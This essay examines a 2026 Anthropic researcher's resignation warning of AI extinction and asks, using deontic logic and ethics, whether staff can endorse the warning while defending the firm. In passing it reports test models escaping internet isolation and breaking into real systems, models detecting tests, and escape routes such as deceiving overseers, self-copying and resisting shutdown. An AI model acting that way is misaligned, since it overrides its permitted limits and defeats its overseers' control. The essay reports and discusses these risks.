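# Agreeing with a colleague's AI extinction warning while defending the firm you both worked for

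## What was said in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, replied publicly that night, confirming that AI developers fear human extinction. Both stayed at the company, and Hubinger said he believed it was trying its best.

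Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, traces Anthropic's reputation as the more safety-minded of the leading companies to 2021, when its founders left OpenAI to start it. That reputation had mostly held, even though several researchers had resigned from AI companies in earlier years with public warnings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that most of the criticism had fallen on OpenAI, but Coxon criticised both companies.

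### What the researchers are afraid of

Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Pretraining gives a model much of its ability but does not determine how the model will use it. Alignment addresses that by making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it reported a fourth in the week Coxon resigned. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes how Anthropic's explanation changed. In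 July the company attributed the break-ins more to operational failures than to alignment failures; in September it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Some of the security experts Hall interviewed still saw a newer, faster version of an old computer-security problem.

The fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody in the exchange claimed that current test models could end humanity. If a test model breaks out of its enclosure, engineers can find and fix the problem, but they might not get the chance with a superintelligent one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists ways a sufficiently autonomous system could escape control, including deceiving its overseers, copying itself and resisting shutdown.

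Researchers expect to get there through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps design and train a more capable successor. Each successor does this work better and faster, so the interval between generations shrinks until people can no longer follow what is going on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes this as hypothetical. In its August safety report, Anthropic rated the risk that AI would carry out research leading to catastrophe as low, but it was already less confident of that rating than before. Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that the company also reported "early signs of potential acceleration".

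### Coxon's thread

Most reporters date the thread to Tuesday 8 September. Nolan gives Monday, and Maxwell's copies of the posts are dated 9 September, probably because of a time zone difference.

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that only four months of that time were at Anthropic, so most of his inside experience of a frontier developer came from OpenAI. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, which quotes most of the thread, reports that he moved partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously. Within months he had concluded that no company could yet be trusted to build AI that outperforms humans across a broad range of tasks.

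In his opening post, Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He predicted that superhuman systems would arrive soon and could hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. Most of the coverage repeated his claim that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon expected some readers to take this for advertising, since critics of both companies have long said that talk of danger makes the products look powerful and the shares valuable. He replied that insiders play down the danger in public. Executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", he wrote, and he had heard the same people express fear in private.

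He criticized the two companies for different reasons. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must do it themselves, despite the risk. He objected to that conclusion, calling it a "hubristic gamble" to accept the race and enter what he termed the endgame, and said such a gamble should not be launched from a private company's Slack, its workplace chat software. He said that trying to "speedrun" alignment, or solve it at top speed during the race, "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

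Coxon wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable. Under such agreements, companies would deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He was less hopeful about a global race, and said that preventing one might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He ended by asking his fellow researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

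In an interview with Axios the next day, Coxon clarified and partly softened his accusation, saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He described what sometimes felt to him like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing on. He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which makes their behaviour in tests a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere. He said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. His case against the company therefore rests on his judgement that taking part in the race, at this level of danger and with this little understanding, is itself irresponsible, not on a breach he witnessed.

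The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two days later Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million views. Jan Leike's May 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which made a similar complaint about safety, had drawn 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

### The replies from inside Anthropic

Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic, his employer, "is trying its best", but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that one was on the way.

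He soon qualified this in a further post, writing that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that builds smarter versions of itself, and said this "is happening faster than we thought". The British radio station Gaydio carried the post in a Sky News report.

The 10% is a personal judgement. It isn't based on a company forecast, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The Next Web points out that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero. But 10% is not an unusual estimate. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel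 prize for work underlying modern AI, has put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%.

Reporters disagreed about Hubinger's job, which matters a little because the weight of the reply depends on who made it. Maxwell, Nolan and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) all say he leads alignment science, while Hall more cautiously calls him "an alignment science lead". Fortune called him "head of alignment", and The Next Web described him as a serving executive. In February 2026, his own profile on the forum LessWrong gave his title as "Head of Alignment Stress-Testing", a narrower job that involves finding weak points in the company's safety methods. He may have changed jobs after that. The safest description is that he leads alignment research at Anthropic and does not run the company. When he wrote "we do not yet have a plan", he was describing the state of his own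 field.

Marks wrote at greater length and began his thread by saying he was writing in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. (Axios reported that he leads scalable oversight, while Nolan reported that he leads a team called Cognitive Oversight.) He called Coxon's thread "very worth reading". He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, possibly within the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He offered this as a general impression, without figures. If he is right, concern is strongest among the people with the most information and the most power to act on it.

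He also wrote that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He was as frank as Hubinger about alignment, explaining that engineers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, as they can with ordinary software. They have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior", but none that do so robustly. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make current AIs good enough at alignment work that they can align their successors better than people can align today's AIs. The plan therefore relies on recursive self-improvement, the process that frightens Hubinger. He added that many staff desperately want to slow down, and he had signed an open letter to that effect in July. He closed by saying he was at Anthropic because he hoped his safety research would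 make the worst outcomes less likely.

Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also largely agreed. He told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) opens with his remark that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

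The pattern extended beyond Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's post. According to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

### The warning, the charge and the defence

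Much of the coverage treated this as a single act of agreement. Hall wrote that Hubinger "agreed with Coxon", and Axios wrote that he had "publicly backed" Coxon. Nolan wrote, more precisely, that the two employees had confirmed some of Coxon's assertions. Which assertions they confirmed matters because Coxon had made separate claims about danger and conduct.

The claim about danger is that AI may soon kill everyone and that the people building it believe this. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all endorse this warning, though their timetables differ slightly. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, and Marks of the next few years. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, and he did not say how much of that risk he expects before 2030. Someone could therefore accept all of Hubinger's reply and still think Coxon's date is too early.

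Only Coxon plainly makes the claim about conduct, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly. Hubinger follows "Jacob is correct here" with a sentence about what developers believe, reusing Coxon's words "earnestly believe". The natural reading is that he was vouching for Coxon's report of that belief. He did not repeat the claim about conduct, and his own comments on Anthropic's conduct were kinder. Marks recommended the whole thread without judging either company, although a critic could use his remark about commercial incentives. Benton's "broadly accurate" is too brief to show whether he agreed with the claim about conduct.

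People who defend Anthropic may claim that the company is doing its best, that it is right to build frontier models, or that its staff are right to stay, but they do not always claim all three. Hubinger vouched for the company's effort but did not argue in his reply that it should be building frontier models at all. Marks explained why he works there, not why the company should exist. Coxon and Marks both mentioned the argument that a careful developer should build because careless ones will build anyway. Coxon described it as his colleagues' reasoning in order to reject it, and Marks listed it among the causes of developers' behaviour without saying whether he found it convincing.

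Hubinger's position combines the warning with some form of the defence and leaves the charge aside. Many people who work at frontier developers hold variations of it. Outsiders found this bewildering, and some took it for hypocrisy or salesmanship. Is it consistent to believe that a technology has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone, that nobody has a plan for controlling it, and that a company racing to build it is doing its best? If it is consistent, is it justified?

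## What it takes for the warning and the defence to be consistent

Someone who accepts the warning and defends the firm could hold contradictory beliefs, hold conflicting views about what anyone ought to do, or act against their own conclusions. Avoiding one of these inconsistencies does not guarantee avoiding the others.

### Whether both beliefs can be true

Two beliefs are consistent if both could be true at once. The warning that AI may kill everyone describes a danger, and the defence that the firm is trying its best describes how hard some people are working. A crew can do its best on a ship that will probably sink, and Hubinger could likewise believe both the warning and the defence without contradicting himself.

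Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10% need not count against his employer. A sceptic might say that a firm doing its best would have brought the danger down by now, but the estimate was about AI in general, not the firm's models, and it has to allow for bad decisions by anyone who builds or governs AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices could make it very small. Someone who agrees with him can still put the chance of extinction above 10% if they doubt that people will make those choices.

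Coxon's charge that Anthropic is not acting responsibly is harder to reconcile with Hubinger's remark that it is trying its best. If acting responsibly just means making an honest effort, the two men contradict each other. But "responsibly" often means something stricter. A surgeon who has never performed a heart transplant can try as hard as anyone could and still act irresponsibly by starting one. She should decline to begin, because her best is not good enough for that operation.

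Coxon seems to have had such a standard in mind when he demanded "extraordinary confidence" of anyone rushing alignment. That confidence is a condition for being entitled to make the attempt. The Next Web points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. He could therefore accept Hubinger's remark about effort in full and still call the work inadequate.

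Whether Hubinger's admission that there is no plan concedes the charge depends on which rule Anthropic is held to. If the rule is that nobody should build superintelligence without a plan for aligning it, Anthropic has not broken it, because it has not built superintelligence. A stricter rule, against racing towards the point where one would need such a plan, would already count against the company. Amodei (2026) comes close to the stricter rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he calls building AI too fast "reckless" and says that "we must slow the pace". He does not conclude that Anthropic had been reckless, and writes that it had tried to put caution before speed. Still, a reader who takes both remarks at face value has most of what Coxon needs to support the charge.

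"Best" is also ambiguous, because it depends on which options are being compared. Once the patient is open on the table, the surgeon may be doing the best anyone could, even if it would have been best to refuse that morning. Likewise, Anthropic may be building AI as safely as it can, even if it would be best for it not to build AI at all.

### Gentle murder

Many defenders go further than pointing to the firm's effort and argue that it ought to build. They say everyone ought to stop, but since others won't, a careful firm ought to build more safely than they would. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it held that one lab pausing alone would mainly change who leads the field. A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Amodei calls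 everyone stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants everyone to slow down instead, but the argument takes the same form.

People often make claims of this form, though this one looks contradictory because "everyone" includes the careful firm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines a contrary-to-duty obligation as one that tells us what ought to be the case if something wrong is true. For example, you should not have hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise. We need such duties because people do neglect their other duties, and what they do next matters.

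The simplest formal logic of obligation nevertheless turns these harmless sentences into contradictions, and the place where it goes wrong matters for the defence. Standard deontic logic, which grew out of work by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, adds a single symbol to ordinary logic: O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out its rules, of which these matter here:

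- Distribution: if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*. In symbols, O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*).
- No conflicts: if it ought to be that *p*, then it is not the case that it ought to be that not-*p*. In symbols, O*p* → ¬O¬*p*.
- Inheritance: if *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*.

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published the paradox of gentle murder. Let *m* stand for "Smith murders Jones" and *g* for "Smith murders Jones gently". The argument runs:

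1. O¬*m*. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. *m* → O*g*. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently.
3. *m*. Smith does murder Jones.
4. O*g*. So he ought to murder Jones gently (from 2 and 3).
5. *g* → *m*. Murdering someone gently is murdering them, as a matter of logic.
6. O*g* → O*m*. This follows from 5 by inheritance.
7. O*m*. So Smith ought to murder Jones (from 4 and 6).
8. ¬O¬*m*. By the rule against conflicts, it is not the case that Smith ought not to murder Jones. This contradicts line 1.

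Line 7 would be a bad conclusion even without the contradiction. The same argument can be made with a company in Smith's place. The company ought not to build a dangerous technology, but if it does, it ought to build it carefully. It does build it, so it ought to build it carefully. Building carefully is a way of building, so the conclusion is that it ought to build it. Nobody accepts this reasoning about murder, but with AI it is easy to move from "we ought to do this carefully" to "we ought to do this". Evidence that a company is careful does not show that it should be doing the work at all.

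Logicians still disagree about how to resolve Forrester's puzzle, which Hector-Neri Castañeda called the deepest paradox of deontic logic in a 1985 talk. Some philosophers answered that the argument misplaces the word "ought" within the conditional sentence. Forrester himself suspected that the inheritance rule was at fault. In *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Joaquin (2023) argues that the puzzle is badly formed because "ought" applies to instructions, such as "do not murder", and not to descriptions of what someone does.

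Giving up the inheritance rule would not be enough, because Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle does not use it. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. All four sentences could plainly be true together. With *h* for "Jones goes to help" and *t* for "Jones tells them", they become O*h*, O(*h* → *t*), ¬*h* → O¬*t* and ¬*h*. The first two give O*t* by distribution, and the last two give O¬*t* by ordinary logic. So Jones ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which the rule against conflicts forbids.

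Writing either conditional duty differently removes the contradiction, but the new formula then follows from one of the other sentences. If the duty not to tell becomes O(¬*h* → ¬*t*), it follows from O*h* alone, as does the opposite formula, O(¬*h* → *t*), so it cannot express a separate duty about what to do after failing to help. If the duty to tell becomes *h* → O*t* instead, it follows from the fact that Jones stayed at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nearly universal agreement that no combination of this "ought" with the ordinary logical "if" can represent the sentences adequately.

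The trouble arises because standard deontic logic classes each possible course of events, or "world", as either acceptable or unacceptable. Whatever ought to be the case holds in every acceptable world. Every world in which Smith murders Jones is unacceptable, so the logic cannot rank a gentle murder above a violent one.

A conditional duty supplies the ranking. Logicians write it O(*g* | *m*), meaning that *g* ought to be the case given *m*. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) gives the usual definition, on which the formula is true when *g* holds in all the best of the worlds where *m* holds. In an example with three worlds, Smith leaves Jones alone in the best, murders him gently in a worse one, and murders him violently in the worst. The best world contains no murder, so Smith ought not to murder Jones. In the better of the two murder worlds the murder is gentle,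 so O(*g* | *m*) is also true. Both duties still hold if Smith does murder Jones. This one arrangement of worlds therefore makes all of Forrester's premises true, which proves them consistent.

His derivation fails at line 4. In this logic, *m* and O(*g* | *m*) do not together yield O*g*, so it does not follow that Smith ought to murder Jones. The most that follows is O(*m* | *m*), that murder ought to occur given that it occurs. Philosophers have argued about whether that makes sense, but it is harmless here because no rule allows us to drop the condition.

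"Everyone ought to stop, but given that others will race, we ought to build more safely" can have this form, and it is then no more contradictory than "don't murder, but if you do, be gentle". But someone who murders gently has still broken the duty not to murder. Other conditions do remove a duty. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) formalises a rule against killing a dog called Fido and a rule requiring it when Fido is attacking a child. On a natural reading, someone who kills Fido to save the child has broken no duty. A defender of Anthropic needs to decide whether the race makes building permissible, as the attack does with killing Fido, or whether the company is committing a wrong in the least harmful way available. The answer depends largely on whether the condition describes the company's own conduct or that of others.

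### Whose conduct counts as fixed

Smith ought to be gentle if he murders, but he should go home while he still can. A conditional duty becomes a plain one only when the agent can no longer change whether the condition holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a promise made on Monday to help a friend on Friday. If you fail to turn up, you ought to apologise on Saturday. Deciding on Wednesday not to go doesn't replace your duty to help with a duty to apologise, because you can still change your mind. Otherwise, you could escape a duty just by deciding to break it. Some philosophers therefore require the condition to be "settled", or unalterable, before anyone relies on it.

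Anthropic's leaders cannot settle the matter by saying "given that we are building this, we ought to build it carefully", because they choose every day whether to build. They are in the position of the person on Wednesday. "Given that our rivals are racing, we ought to build carefully" is a better argument, since the leaders do not choose what OpenAI does, let alone what Chinese companies do.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter explored the difference in 1986 with the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith had introduced in the 1970s. In the version retold in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019), the professor is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, so the book would get no review, which is the worst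 outcome. If he declines, somebody less suitable can do it. Should he accept?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the rival answers. Possibilists judge an act by the best the agent could go on to do, so they tell the reviewer to accept, since he could accept and write the review. Actualists judge it by what the agent would in fact do, so they tell him to decline. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes an awkward consequence of Jackson and Pargetter's actualism, which is that he ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write, though he cannot do both. They replied that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review, so if he did accept and write it, the duty to decline would lapse.

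Their way of separating the duties also helps in judging the firm. A companion post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), quotes them distinguishing how to evaluate options from which options to compare, the latter depending on the question asked. A confident yes to "Should Anthropic build and stop in time?" does not imply a yes to "Should Anthropic build?" Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A possibilist can approve of building because the company could keep its word, while an actualist's judgement depends on whether it would.

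Coxon's remark to Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners is a prediction about this. The Next Web adds that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for more capable models, that was meant to hold regardless of what others did. Amodei replies that the company has at times given up revenue or part of its lead. Whoever is right, a defender has to be consistent about how much choice the company has. It would be odd to treat its building of AI as unalterable when claiming credit for its care, and then treat its future conduct as entirely free when promising that it will stop.

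Relying on predictions about rivals raises no such difficulty. Possibilists require an agent to follow the best series of acts she can perform, and that series includes only her own acts. Actualists and possibilists can therefore agree that Anthropic should base its decisions on what it expects its rivals to do. But Anthropic can safely rely on those predictions only to the extent that it has no influence over its rivals, and Amodei says it has a good deal. He treats the race as given, yet he argues that responsible practices at Anthropic spread to competitors and concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

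The argument works better for an employee than for a chief executive. Hubinger does not decide whether Anthropic builds frontier models, so "given that Anthropic is building, I ought to work on alignment there" rests on something he may be unable to change. The same argument would be much weaker coming from Amodei. An employee can therefore have a sound reason to stay at a firm even if its leaders have none to keep building.

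Jackson's 1987 paper "Group Morality" argues that a group can act wrongly even though each member acts rightly, given what the others do. If all the traffic on a motorway is going too fast, a driver who braked alone would cause a pile-up, so each driver is right to keep up. The drivers as a group still act wrongly, because they could all slow down together. The AI industry may be in the same position, with a duty to stop that falls on the firms together rather than on each one alone. Anthropic's argument in June about pausing alone is the lone driver's argument. If it holds, the warning is a criticism of the industry as a whole, and Anthropic does no wrong by building AI.

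A driver may keep up with traffic because braking would cause a crash, but a firm that makes this comparison has to show that its own withdrawal would do similar harm. The danger of braking is also no reason to move to the front and set a pace that the drivers behind feel they have to match. A firm that uses this excuse should at least want the whole industry to slow down, and be ready to slow down with it. Amodei's call for common limits on the pace of AI is what one would hope to hear from such a firm.

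### Acting on one's own verdict

A researcher whose beliefs and duties are consistent may still act against them. Philosophers say a person shows weakness of will when she freely does one thing while judging that, all things considered, she ought to do another. For example, a smoker may light a cigarette while sincerely thinking she shouldn't.

Staying at Anthropic shows weakness of will only in someone who has concluded that they themselves should leave. A person can believe that AI may kill everyone, or that the industry ought to slow down, without reaching that conclusion. Marks acts on his own judgement by going to work, if he really believes that his research there may help. According to The Next Web, Coxon and Hubinger differed on whether the argument about competitors was good enough to justify continuing to work there. Coxon decided it was not and resigned, while Hubinger decided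 it was and stayed, so neither went against his own judgement. A colleague who agreed with Coxon about that argument but stayed for the salary or out of attachment to the team would be weak-willed.

Amodei's case is less clear, since he wrote that "we must slow the pace" and has the power to slow one company. It depends on whom he meant by "we". In that essay, he committed Anthropic to take only one step of his plan alone, which was to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Limits on the pace were to come through agreement with other companies, with help from governments. If he meant that the industry must slow down together, he can press on in the meantime without weakness of will. But if he thinks Anthropic ought to slow down whatever the others do, pressing on at full speed would clearly be weakness of will. By November he was describing voluntary first steps towards a framework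 that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which suggests that he was somewhat drawn to the more demanding reading.

People can also pass this test by adjusting their judgment to fit what they want to do. Suppose that, as Coxon suspected, an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China helps some of his former colleagues justify carrying on. They believe their rivals are dangerous, conclude that they must keep building, and do so. Their actions are consistent with their beliefs, which may be sincere. The fault would lie in how they came to hold those beliefs, and checking them for contradictions would not reveal it.

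### A worked example

Consistency between the warning and the defence settles little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% if every company stops, and 20% if the rivals race and the careful firm stays out. If the firm joins, its safety work lowers the risk by 4 percentage points and the speed it adds to the race raises it by 2, so the risk is 18%. If the added speed raised the risk by 5 points instead, the risk would be 21%.

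| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Every company stops | 1% |
| Rivals race, the firm stays out | 20% |
| The firm joins, and its speed adds 2 points | 18% |
| The firm joins, and its speed adds 5 points | 21% |

At a risk of 18%, the warning is true because the danger is well above Hubinger's one in ten. The defence is also true, if catastrophe is all that counts, because the firm lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. This is also Jackson's kind of case, in which the firm does right given what the others do, but the industry as a whole runs eighteen times the risk it would if everyone stopped.

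At 21% the warning is still true, but the claim that the firm ought to build is false. Nobody has become less sincere or started contradicting themselves. In the notation of conditional duty, O(the firm joins | rivals race) is consistent in both cases, but it becomes false at 21% because the best of the worlds in which rivals race is now one where the firm stays out. The firm's staff could still be trying their best. One of them might be right to stay, if her own work kept the figure from reaching 21.1% and leaving would do no good elsewhere.

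A person can also defend the firm without accepting the warning. If every figure in the first version were a hundred times smaller, the firm would lower the risk from 0.2% to 0.18%. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is overblown could accept those figures and still approve of the firm. How dangerous AI is and whether the firm reduces that danger are separate questions, so agreeing with Coxon about the danger neither supports nor refutes the defence.

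So far the example has assumed that the rivals will race whatever the firm does. Suppose instead that staying out would create some chance of a general stop, and joining would create none. Each percentage point of that chance takes 0.19 points off the 20% risk of staying out, because the risk under a general stop is only 1%. Once the chance passes roughly 10.5%, staying out is safer than joining, which carries an 18% risk. If the firm could do more for a general stop from inside the race, the comparison would favour joining. Joining a race lowers the risk by only 2 points, while a general stop lowers it by 19, so even a modest influence on the rivals could determine which choice is safer.

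The claim that Anthropic ought to build AI requires more than staff who are frank about the danger and hold consistent views, since a firm that was making things worse could have such staff. Amodei states the further premise it needs, which is that by operating in the right way, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He says that its safety practices spread to other companies, which lowers the risk, and that being ahead accelerates AI development, which raises it. He believes the company's record supports the strategy, but he does not estimate the size of either effect, and the defence depends on which is larger.

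## The case for staying at the firm

### The founding argument

The case for building frontier models at all goes back to *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published in 2023 as it was starting to release Claude. Several of the company's founders had worked in 2019 on scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. The computing power used for the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and the founders thought AI might equal or surpass people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. They wrote that they might have preferred the change to take centuries, but had to prepare for what they expected to happen.

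They also believed that nobody knew how to make such a system behave well. People checking the work of an AI more capable than themselves would be like a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. AI will probably keep improving quickly, and could transform society within about a decade.
2. This will happen whether or not Anthropic takes part.
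3. Nobody knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, and failure could be catastrophic.
4. Learning how to make it safe requires experiments on models at or near the frontier.
5. An organisation that puts safety first therefore needs such models, and can only be sure of having them if it builds them.
6. The good such an organisation does through its safety work outweighs the harm it does by speeding AI up.
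7. Anthropic is such an organisation and will remain one.
8. So Anthropic should build frontier models.

Anthropic argued at length that progress would be fast, that safety was an unsolved problem and that safety research needed large models. It did not argue that others would build powerful AI without it, although its conclusion depends on that claim. It admitted that the danger of speeding AI up created "a difficult trade-off" and described how it tried to manage it. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable. After training the first Claude in spring 2022, it kept the model for safety research until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These practices are evidence of restraint, but they don't show that the firm does more good than harm.

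In *Anthropic*, a published note on the document, Matuschak objects that the company said nothing about incentives, though its founders, funders and staff would all face strong incentives to go faster. He adds that it did not explain how its work would affect other companies, or why they would pay attention to safety research it published. That is a serious omission if rivals are the reason for building AI, because a safety technique that only Anthropic uses does not make its rivals' models safer.

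Anthropic said when it would change course. If alignment proved hard but solvable, the company would look for safe ways to train powerful AI and spread those methods. If alignment proved essentially impossible, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic's role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". That worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems existed, so the company said it should act as though it might be in the worst case unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

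A firm can act on that assumption while studying models near the frontier, but doing so is harder while it pushes the frontier forward. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about Claude 3 Opus and its successors, which Anthropic described as advancing the frontier.

### Amodei's middle way

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that by September 2026 Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". The founding argument is a reason for a careful company not to fall far behind, but it doesn't justify being in front. Amodei offers a reason for being in front in his two essays.

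In September, Amodei wrote that the company had sought "a middle way" between abstaining from AI and building it too fast. He said abstaining would either deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about a renaissance of democracy and freedom. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

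These are reasons against a general halt, but they bear much less on whether Anthropic should take part. If it withdrew and its rivals carried on, people would still get the cures, perhaps a little later, and OpenAI and Google would still be competing with Chinese companies. For the benefits to count in Anthropic's favour, its defenders have to show that the company brings them sooner or makes people more likely to survive to enjoy them.

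Amodei makes the second of those claims, and it depends on his view that the outcome of AI is not a matter of chance. In the November essay, he recalls that when he was working on AI's risks in 2016, the lack of easy answers made him wonder whether to work in the field at all. Part of his answer was that developers' choices change the risk. Whether criminals can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how its developers test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back if something looks wrong. He adds that well-built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

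There may be no choice now available that would make the risk small. Amodei thinks the right choices could, whereas Hubinger says there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both could be right if someone finds a plan in time, but then Amodei's confidence depends on research that nobody has done yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that the right choices could make the risk small more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

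Amodei answers the question about other companies with what he calls the race to the top. He says this means making safety something that companies compete on, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its detailed analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

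This mechanism is plausible, and it gives the company a reason to lead, since rivals care more about losing staff to the company in front. Leading also speeds up the whole field, however, and Amodei notes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues from this that leading gives Anthropic only some extra influence over its rivals' safety practices, while also pushing them to build superintelligence sooner. Anyone defending the firm as it now stands has to believe that this added influence justifies speeding up development.

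Until 2026 Amodei saw little point in slowing down. He argues that developers would not have known how to use the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, because the models of the day could barely act or deceive. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research, so researchers could make good use of a slower pace. He also thinks the matter is urgent, because AI has been doing more of the work of building its successors since about the summer, and because he fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

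His middle way has therefore changed since 2023, when it meant staying near the frontier while trying not to speed up its advance. It now means leading while asking everyone, including Anthropic, to slow down.

### Defending only the job

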